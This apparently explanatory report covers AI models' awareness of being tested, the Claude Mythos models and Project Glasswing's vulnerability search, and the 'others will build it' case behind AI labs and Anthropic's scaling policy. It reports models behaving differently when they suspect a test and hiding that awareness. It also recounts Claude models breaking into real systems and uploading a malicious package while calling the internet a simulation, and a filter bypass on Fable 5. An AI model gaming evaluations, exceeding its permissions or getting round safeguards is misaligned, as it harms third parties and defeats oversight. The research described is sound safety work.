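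The full version has about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions, and the researchers tested 19 models on it. Some questions ask for facts, such as when the developer released the model. Others test whether the model can act on such information. One task gives different instructions to humans and AI systems, such as which language to answer in, so the model has to identify which it is. Many models did badly on this task.

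Base models, which have only learned to predict text, scored much lower than models that companies had trained further as assistants. Evans thinks companies were already trying to make their assistants aware of their situation, so the scores are weaker evidence that this awareness emerges without deliberate training. Still, some answers went beyond what anyone had obviously taught. When asked to write at length about itself, Claude 3 Opus correctly guessed that it might be in a study of self-awareness in language models, though the question had not mentioned one.

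In 2025, Needham and colleagues studied only whether models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models which were tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a score of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A score of 0.83 means the model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time.

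| Transcripts | Best models | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.71–0.77 | 0.81 |
| Agents using tools | up to 0.95 | 0.996 |

The models noticed artificial web pages and typical test formatting, and some could name the test. They also guessed "test" too often.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer material and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Model size may also matter, since Anthropic's lowest score came from Haiku 4.5, which belongs to its smallest class of model. Rewording the question could change a model's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between some of the models.

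A model's ability to recognise tests can make test results misleading even if most of the conversations it flags as tests are real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in a thousand is a test, and that a model flags 80% of tests but also 20% of ordinary conversations. In a million conversations, it will flag 800 tests and 199,800 ordinary conversations, so 99.6% of its flags will be wrong. If it behaves differently whenever it flags a conversation, most test results will be misleading. If it also becomes careless in those conversations, it will be careless in a fifth of its conversations with real people.

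### What models think without being asked

Needham's and Li's teams both asked the models directly, so they measured what models can recognise when prompted. What a model notices on its own is harder to measure. Testers usually search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, and by that measure most models seem fairly unaware. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models made such remarks in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition.

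*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AISI found a reason to distrust that measure when it compared two Claude models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model would have seemed less aware to anyone who counted only unprompted remarks. It scored higher when asked, but this does not prove that it had noticed during the task, because the question itself might have prompted the thought.

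Anthropic has also looked in its models' internal activity for signs that they are aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such signs appeared without any written mention of a test in 6.5% of the model's turns, while the model mentioned a test in 1.1%. In June 2026, Anthropic described test awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized".

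A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. Researchers who inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models found at most small effects on the models' answers. There is stronger evidence of an effect in closed models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes similar experiments that Apollo Research, the testing organisation Hobbhahn works for, ran with OpenAI on OpenAI models. Removing the remarks made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common.

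### Two models and two stages of training

Hobbhahn also compared two models in which awareness of being tested seemed to come from different stages of training. In an experimental version of OpenAI's o3, this awareness emerged while OpenAI was training the model to be more capable. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it seemed to come mostly from alignment training, though Hobbhahn was less sure of this and asked an Anthropic researcher in the audience to correct him if he was wrong.

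OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, during one stretch of reinforcement learning, the share of safety tests in which its model remarked on the test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not yet begun safety training and was not training the model on safety tests. This is the best evidence that situational awareness can emerge without anyone intending it.

Incentives made a difference, though. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model read that a high score would block its release, and its reasoning about the test increased sharply over training. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block release, there was no such increase.

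These results suggest that developers' choices affect how much awareness a model acquires and when, but it is less clear that they can prevent it. Claude Opus 4.5 was about as likely to mention tests as Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. In another experiment, the researchers removed from the training material every example that mentioned a test, and such mentions still became more common. Hobbhahn concluded that models trained with reinforcement learning will probably develop this awareness by default.

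The case that situational awareness will emerge anyway is therefore strong, but it depends on companies continuing to train models in roughly the same way. An AI company that changes its training may change the result, whereas viruses keep mutating even if a virologist stops an experiment.

Later training can also make situational awareness harder to see. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, reasoning about how the task was graded or supervised fell from 54.9% in the experimental version of o3 to 2.7% in the released version. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about grading and supervision or had only stopped writing those thoughts down.

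### Teaching, testing and building study models

People use the prediction that models will become situationally aware to justify three different activities, which depend on different premises.

Developers deliberately teach models accurate facts about themselves. The case for doing this assumes that models would have learned these facts anyway (the arrival premise) and that teaching them doesn't also make them better at spotting tests (independence). Some early evidence supports independence. In the 2023 version of the Situational Awareness Dataset, telling a model that it was a language model raised its scores by 9 to 21 percentage points on questions about how it could influence the world. It had mixed effects on recognising the stage of a model's lifecycle, which is closer to recognising a test.

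A model's ignorance of its situation also causes problems. Hobbhahn describes a test in which an OpenAI model from the o4-mini series did not accept that a model called o4 existed, so the testers had to rewrite the scenario around its false beliefs. But a developer can often put the facts in the prompt when the model needs them, which is safer for facts specific to one job because the prompt is easy to change.

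Researchers also publish tests of situational awareness. A public test could help developers train the trait, so the case for publishing depends on that effect being small and on somebody using the results to reduce risk. Evans thought that publishing the dataset added little risk because it was tiny compared with the material companies already used to train assistants, and was not set up for efficient training. He added that people who learn how to increase the trait can probably also learn to decrease it.

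That defence was reasonable for one dataset, but models also learn from what researchers write about tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that models trained on knowledge of how evaluations work may score as safer, even when they never mention a test. Each new publication about the problem could make it slightly worse. The research does have protective uses, though. As part of its pre-release assessments, AISI has asked models whether they recognise tests, and Li's team published software that shows testers which of their tests are too easy to spot.

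Researchers train small models to be situationally aware so that they can study the trait. As in gain-of-function research, the value of the results depends heavily on how closely the trained version resembles one that would emerge on its own. Containment is much easier, though, because the models are usually weak and the behaviour harmless. In one such experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with users.

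Donnelly and colleagues investigated whether existing tools could detect a model's awareness of being tested when the model does not mention it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they recognise a test. Further training made the model use the symbol without discussing the test. They could then compare the symbol with the output of tools that examine the model's internal activity. None of the three kinds of tool they tried consistently beat chance.

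The finding is a useful warning to companies that rely on such tools, but the study model has a weakness of its own.

| Material | Used the symbol when not told whether it was a test | Used the symbol when told it was a test |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Workplace scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave | 0.2% | 0.4% |
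| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The model used the symbol for nearly every exam question but rarely for safety tests, which matter more. The original Qwen model had mentioned the test's purpose in about 14% of its responses to both the harmful requests and the workplace scenarios, so the symbol probably misses many cases of awareness. The tools may have failed partly because the researchers checked them against this unreliable label. The experiment was still worth doing because it cost little and put nobody at risk, but success on such a model would not show that a tool works on a frontier model.

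### Keeping the information out of training

The opposite policy is to remove information about AI, and especially about how people test it, from the training data. A model trained without this information should be worse at recognising safety tests. Filtering has worked for knowledge of biological weapons in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a newer method that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents and does less damage to useful abilities.

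Nobody seems to have tried to prevent situational awareness in a large model by filtering its training data. The closest discussion of the drawbacks is in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), which considers removing text about consciousness so that a model's statements about its own experience would be better evidence. According to the paper, the model might then struggle to write coherently about consciousness, and the filtering would probably lower its overall quality and commercial value. Removing all text about AI would do more damage, because the model could no longer help people study or build AI systems.

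The model might also piece together the deleted facts from the thousands of documents that surrounded them. Evans describes experiments in which researchers trained a model on single pairs of numbers that followed a rule, such as multiplying by three and adding one. No single pair was enough to reveal the rule, but the model could state it after training.

Even perfect filtering would not hide what a model sees in use. Cotra imagines developers trying in 2025 to convince a model that the year is still 2023 and that it is still in training, when it is already in use everywhere and has visibly changed the world. Developers will also want to give their models more information, because informed models are more valuable.

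A narrower version is more promising. Developers could teach a model that it is an AI system while withholding test questions, transcripts and detailed accounts of test design. The model would lose little usefulness, since customers rarely need that material. But this would not have prevented the increase in OpenAI's model, which happened during reinforcement learning. Developers would also still need realistic tests.

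### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened in hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The prompts also set no limits on where they could search. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

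In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers get Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. The model used a password that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation.

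Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), mostly accepted that explanation. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said that situational awareness helps a model make good decisions but that Claude had misjudged its situation. The September assessment withdrew much of this because further experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had been reasoning towards a convenient conclusion.

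Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence that the model had seen during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It could recognise the evidence but had interpreted it differently while pursuing its task.

The researchers then replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added hints that the system was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It always abandoned that way of uploading the package only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of those replays.

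### Would better awareness have helped?

The other models made different mistakes, so better awareness would have helped some more than others.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What stopped it in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | An outright statement that the system was real, or a fresh reminder of the limits |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real |
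| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A notice that it had no permission |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Not tested |

More accurate beliefs would probably have helped the research model most. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and got the answer wrong. Later it recognised a real company and stopped, though it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real, it stopped every time.

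Opus 4.7 already knew that it was attacking a real company, but it didn't know what it was allowed to do. It had found a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and assumed that the organisers had included it. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice refusing access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining contact was read-only. An explicit message from the operator reduced the share to zero.

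Better information would have removed some of Mythos 5's excuses, but it would probably not have been enough on its own. Mythos 5 thought the internet was fake partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, so teaching it that the current date is probably later than its training data suggests might have helped a little. But stronger hints changed what it wrote far more than what it did, and Anthropic had reported in June that the model seemed to know when its reckless actions crossed a line.

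Anthropic suspects that training contributed. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This fits Needham's finding that models guess too often that they are being tested. The evidence is thin, though. Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and became less likely to do so as training went on.

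The incidents also had simpler remedies. Cutting off internet access would have prevented all four. Telling the models truthfully whether they were connected to the internet and which systems they were allowed to attack would probably have prevented most of the harm, without a general increase in situational awareness. The early Opus 4.6 recognised that it had broken its own target and tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work.

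When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for the newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted this way only after writing that the environment was fake. They were right, so the experiment can't show how they would behave on the real internet.

A developer can train a model to respect the same limits whether or not it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic had early versions of training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, adding more of them lowered the median score for biased reasoning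 from 4 to 2 on a ten-point scale.

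## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for software flaws

On 7 April 2026, two months before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploited them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it would instead go to eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

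Anthropic justified this by predicting that other developers would soon have similar models and that some might not be committed to using them safely. It argued that defenders therefore needed a head start.

### How the model finds flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's researchers search a program for vulnerabilities:

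1. They put the program and its source code on a system that is cut off from the internet.
2. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Separate copies of the model each take a file, starting with the most promising. Their instructions amount to a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and writes a report that includes a demonstration.
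5. Another copy judges whether the reported flaw is real and important.

The model found a 16-year-old flaw this way in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices, and it used 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so this caused no trouble. But if somebody built a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice would be numbered 65,535, and the program would write data in the wrong part of memory and crash. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

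That flaw would have been hard to exploit. For most of the history of software, the difficulty of writing exploits has protected people from unfixed flaws. Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Anthropic tested it and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

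### An ability that came with better programming

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Outsiders can't check this account, but it fits a pattern found by the UK's AISI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, close to the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for ordinary software tasks.

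If the account is right, Anthropic was deciding whether to build a model that was better at programming, which it and its rivals wanted to sell anyway. The premise that the capability will emerge regardless is then stronger here than in most of the earlier cases, because every company that improves its coding models is moving towards it. The argument from inevitability therefore fits only Anthropic's deliberate choice of who would use the ability first, since the company did not set out to create the ability in order to protect anyone.

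### The forecast of 6 to 12 months

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic gave a timeframe for its forecast. It expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), which they could release without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview. AISI had tested both models by 22 May, when Anthropic cited the results. "The Last Ones" is a simulated network attack that AISI later used to test open models, and "Cooling Tower" is a second simulation that no model had previously completed.

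| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Completed "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |
| Longest short-form tasks (8 hours or more) solved every time | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Mythos Preview looks better on every row, but the samples are tiny. If the two models were equally good at "The Last Ones", ten attempts each would still produce a gap this large by chance more than a third of the time. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in AISI's earlier tests, Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own.

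OpenAI was finding similar flaws. By June, according to The Hacker News (2026), these included a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari browser. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.6 Sol as Its Most Advanced Cybersecurity AI* reports OpenAI's claim that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched Mythos Preview while producing only a third as much text. OpenAI also said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out a whole attack.

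All of these are closed models. Anthropic warned mainly about models released without safeguards, and open-weight models are the clearest example. If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, anyone with enough hardware could run a comparable model about five months after the April announcement.

Anthropic was therefore right that the capability would spread, but the first models arrived sooner than it predicted. It is less clear that "many" companies had such models by early December, when the forecast window had only just opened. A defender who relied on the forecast would have expected 8 to 14 months to prepare, counting from April, but may have had five before a comparable model was free to download.

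### Did the announcement hasten its rivals?

Anthropic's announcement is very unlikely to have led OpenAI to build GPT-5.5. AISI had results for the model within about six weeks of the announcement, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before it knew what Anthropic would say.

Anthropic's disclosures may have sped up the development of later models. Anthropic told every developer that a general coding model could find flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. It also described its easily copied scaffolding and published figures that others could try to beat. OpenAI then compared Sol directly with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes how the company expanded its own security programme in June and released a fuller version of a specialised model. These steps show that the companies were competing, but OpenAI might have taken them on the same schedule without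 Anthropic's disclosures. There seems to be no direct evidence either way.

Anthropic could not realistically have launched Project Glasswing in secret, because some 50 organisations were involved and there were thousands of flaws to report. Keeping the model out of public use probably did more to keep rivals' work independent than hiding its existence would have, because rivals could not collect its answers for distillation. That protection weakened in June, when Anthropic started selling access to Fable 5.

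### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

According to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which protects millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

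Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects itself. It had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The next table covers flaws of every severity. Its May counts of reports and patches are from Anthropic's public dashboard, as recorded on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and its November figures are from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

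| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23, so the backlog tripled. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual backlog is somewhat smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports are false alarms.

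Verification became the bottleneck because a model can search thousands of files at once, while a person still has to check each serious finding. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to understand the flaw and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably excludes flaws that haven't been patched yet.

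Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product Anthropic built on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They had paid staff and did not need to persuade a stranger that a flaw was real. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes an attempt to give volunteers similar help, in which professional engineers check each finding and then work with the maintainer on the patch.

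A patch protects only the people who install it. It may put others in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Mythos Preview could also turn known flaws into exploits. A programme that finds many old flaws therefore leaves everyone else less time to update.

### What the critics dispute

Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's records nearly five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn ones, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In May, reviewers mostly from outside security firms had confirmed only 62.4% of the high or critical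 ratings they checked. If Anthropic's partners were also counting the model's own ratings, the figure of 10,000 serious flaws could be nearer 6,000. That would still be many serious flaws, and Garrity agrees that AI is very useful for finding them.

Other people were sometimes finding the same flaws. In 18 cases, maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the problem. VulnCheck mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, that the company AISLE had reported and fixed well before Anthropic got to it. Mythos Preview therefore deserves less credit, but the overlap supports Anthropic's belief that such flaws would not stay hidden for long.

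Some critics doubt that the model was special. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the idea that the model is better than others at finding vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) cites a test in which two open-weight models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75. Two of those findings matched flaws Anthropic had showcased. A flaw is easier to find again after somebody has described it, but Anthropic itself says many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities.

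The usual reply is that the danger lay in writing exploits, where the Firefox test showed a much larger improvement. That is a good reason to restrict the model, but it weakens the premise that there was no safer option. If defenders mainly need to find flaws, weaker models could have given them much of the benefit with less risk, though not all of it, because a working exploit helps busy maintainers see which reports to take seriously. And since patching was the bottleneck, money for maintainers might have prevented more harm than a better search tool. Anthropic's $4 million in donations was small compared with its $100 million in credits for using the model.

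The credits also suggest a commercial motive. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is advertising how powerful it is, and partners who used up their free credits would have to pay several times the price of an ordinary model to keep using Mythos. flyingpenguin advised company boards not to pay extra for Mythos until its abilities had been independently verified. AISI, which has no product to sell, found that the model was ahead of everything else it had tested, so the advertising had a factual basis. Anthropic also gave up revenue by restricting the model, though only for two months before it sold a successor.

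According to Epoch AI's summary, critics also argue that Anthropic need not have been so cautious, because GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. But OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-5.5, and AISI's results don't settle whether it was quite as capable. A few months without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare one.

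The objection that most defenders were excluded is harder to answer. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, bringing the total to roughly 200, and estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The project therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic replied that it had chosen organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A fix at one such company can protect millions of customers who never use the model. But a hospital or town council also has badly configured systems of its own, which nobody else will repair.

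### Two releases and a government order

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had filters to block dangerous requests. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards for a general release. It says it doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, but it also warned that somebody would probably find a way round them eventually.

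Three days later, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off both models. The order came after Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

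In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had objected on the day of the order that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It argued that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, and started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale to rate the severity of such bypasses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week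 government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order restricted an ability already available from several other models, and it interrupted defenders' use of Mythos 5. The government's caution is easier to understand because Anthropic had spent two months warning about this class of model. In October, Anthropic replaced the original Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access that any qualifying security team could apply for.

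### Black October

Security experts called a month in which companies and governments disclosed one serious incident after another "Black October". Lake (2026) shows in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that the incidents had little in common. In some, hackers used AI to attack at great speed. In others, AI agents did things nobody had authorised, as Claude models had in the hacking exercises, and some incidents were simply the result of human error.

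The most important was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Attackers could use them to take control of a server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws partly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI claimed credit for its model's role in finding one of them. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that AI also helped to turn the flaws into working attacks and to test the repairs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers using AI exploited it within two weeks, though other reports say the flaws had existed for a decade or more.

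The PHP team released emergency patches on 21 October, but news had leaked overnight and attackers were already trying to use the flaws. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, cites an early count of 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations. Government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline, as did the Internet Archive, but these shutdowns were mostly precautions and do not show that anyone had broken in. By 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed real attacks and given civilian federal agencies three days to finish patching. It is less clear how far those attackers relied on AI.

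Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. This supports giving such models to defenders early. If nobody had looked, a criminal with GLM-5.3 might have found the flaws first, with no patch available. But the defenders used a model from one of Anthropic's rivals, and two critical flaws had remained in some of the most widely used software on the internet after six months of Project Glasswing.

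The preparation time had led to the discovery of many flaws and, at companies that control their own code, to many repairs. It had done much less to speed up the volunteers who write patches or the millions of people who install them. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence had not sped up. Yang hopes that AI will eventually install urgent patches by itself without interrupting websites. In May, Anthropic had advised organisations to install updates faster, require more than a password to log in and keep good records of network activity, and it admitted that none of this advice was new.

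## AI companies that build because others will

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it expected rivals to have similar models soon. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly because of a broader version of that forecast.

### The founding arguments

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway", he continued, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation, and they and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from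 Internal Tech Emails, reproduces it.

Altman went straight from claiming that nobody can stop AI to asking who should build it first, without estimating when Google would succeed or considering whether a well-funded competitor would make Google hurry. Regulation was a possible safer route, and he promised that the new laboratory would support it. But a month later he proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

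The argument also depends on the new builders being more trustworthy than Google, and by September 2017 OpenAI's founders had doubts about one another. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk in an email that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, but that the structure Musk wanted could make Musk a dictator instead. In the same email they told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

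Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) bases the case for building more on what safety researchers need than on who wins. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in models close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. It also expected that, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of it. These arguments support the premise that there is no safer route. Anthropic admitted that safety research at the frontier might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and called the decision a balancing act.

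Anthropic also said it would stop building if making advanced AI safe proved nearly impossible. Its job would then be to sound the alarm and perhaps to help halt AI progress. It warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. A company would have to recognise them while its revenue depended on continuing to build.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since cast some doubt on the 2023 argument, apparently without meaning to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He says that studying them to make later models safe felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, working at the frontier in 2023 taught researchers less about the most serious dangers than *Core views* suggested. Anthropic could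 reply that it had to be at the frontier already when the models became worth studying. That is reasonable, but it justifies years of competition by a benefit that comes only at the end.

### From a pledge to a plan

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development or release.

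Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second allowed this when another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

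On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge altogether.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development or release | Explain the risk, and the decision, in a published report |
| Starting point | High standards, which Anthropic may lower if rivals don't match them | Lower standards, which Anthropic will raise if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
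| Protection of model weights against hostile states | A requirement on Anthropic at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change on the grounds that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", but looks likely enough to prepare for. The same words appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*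 (2026), which took effect in July.

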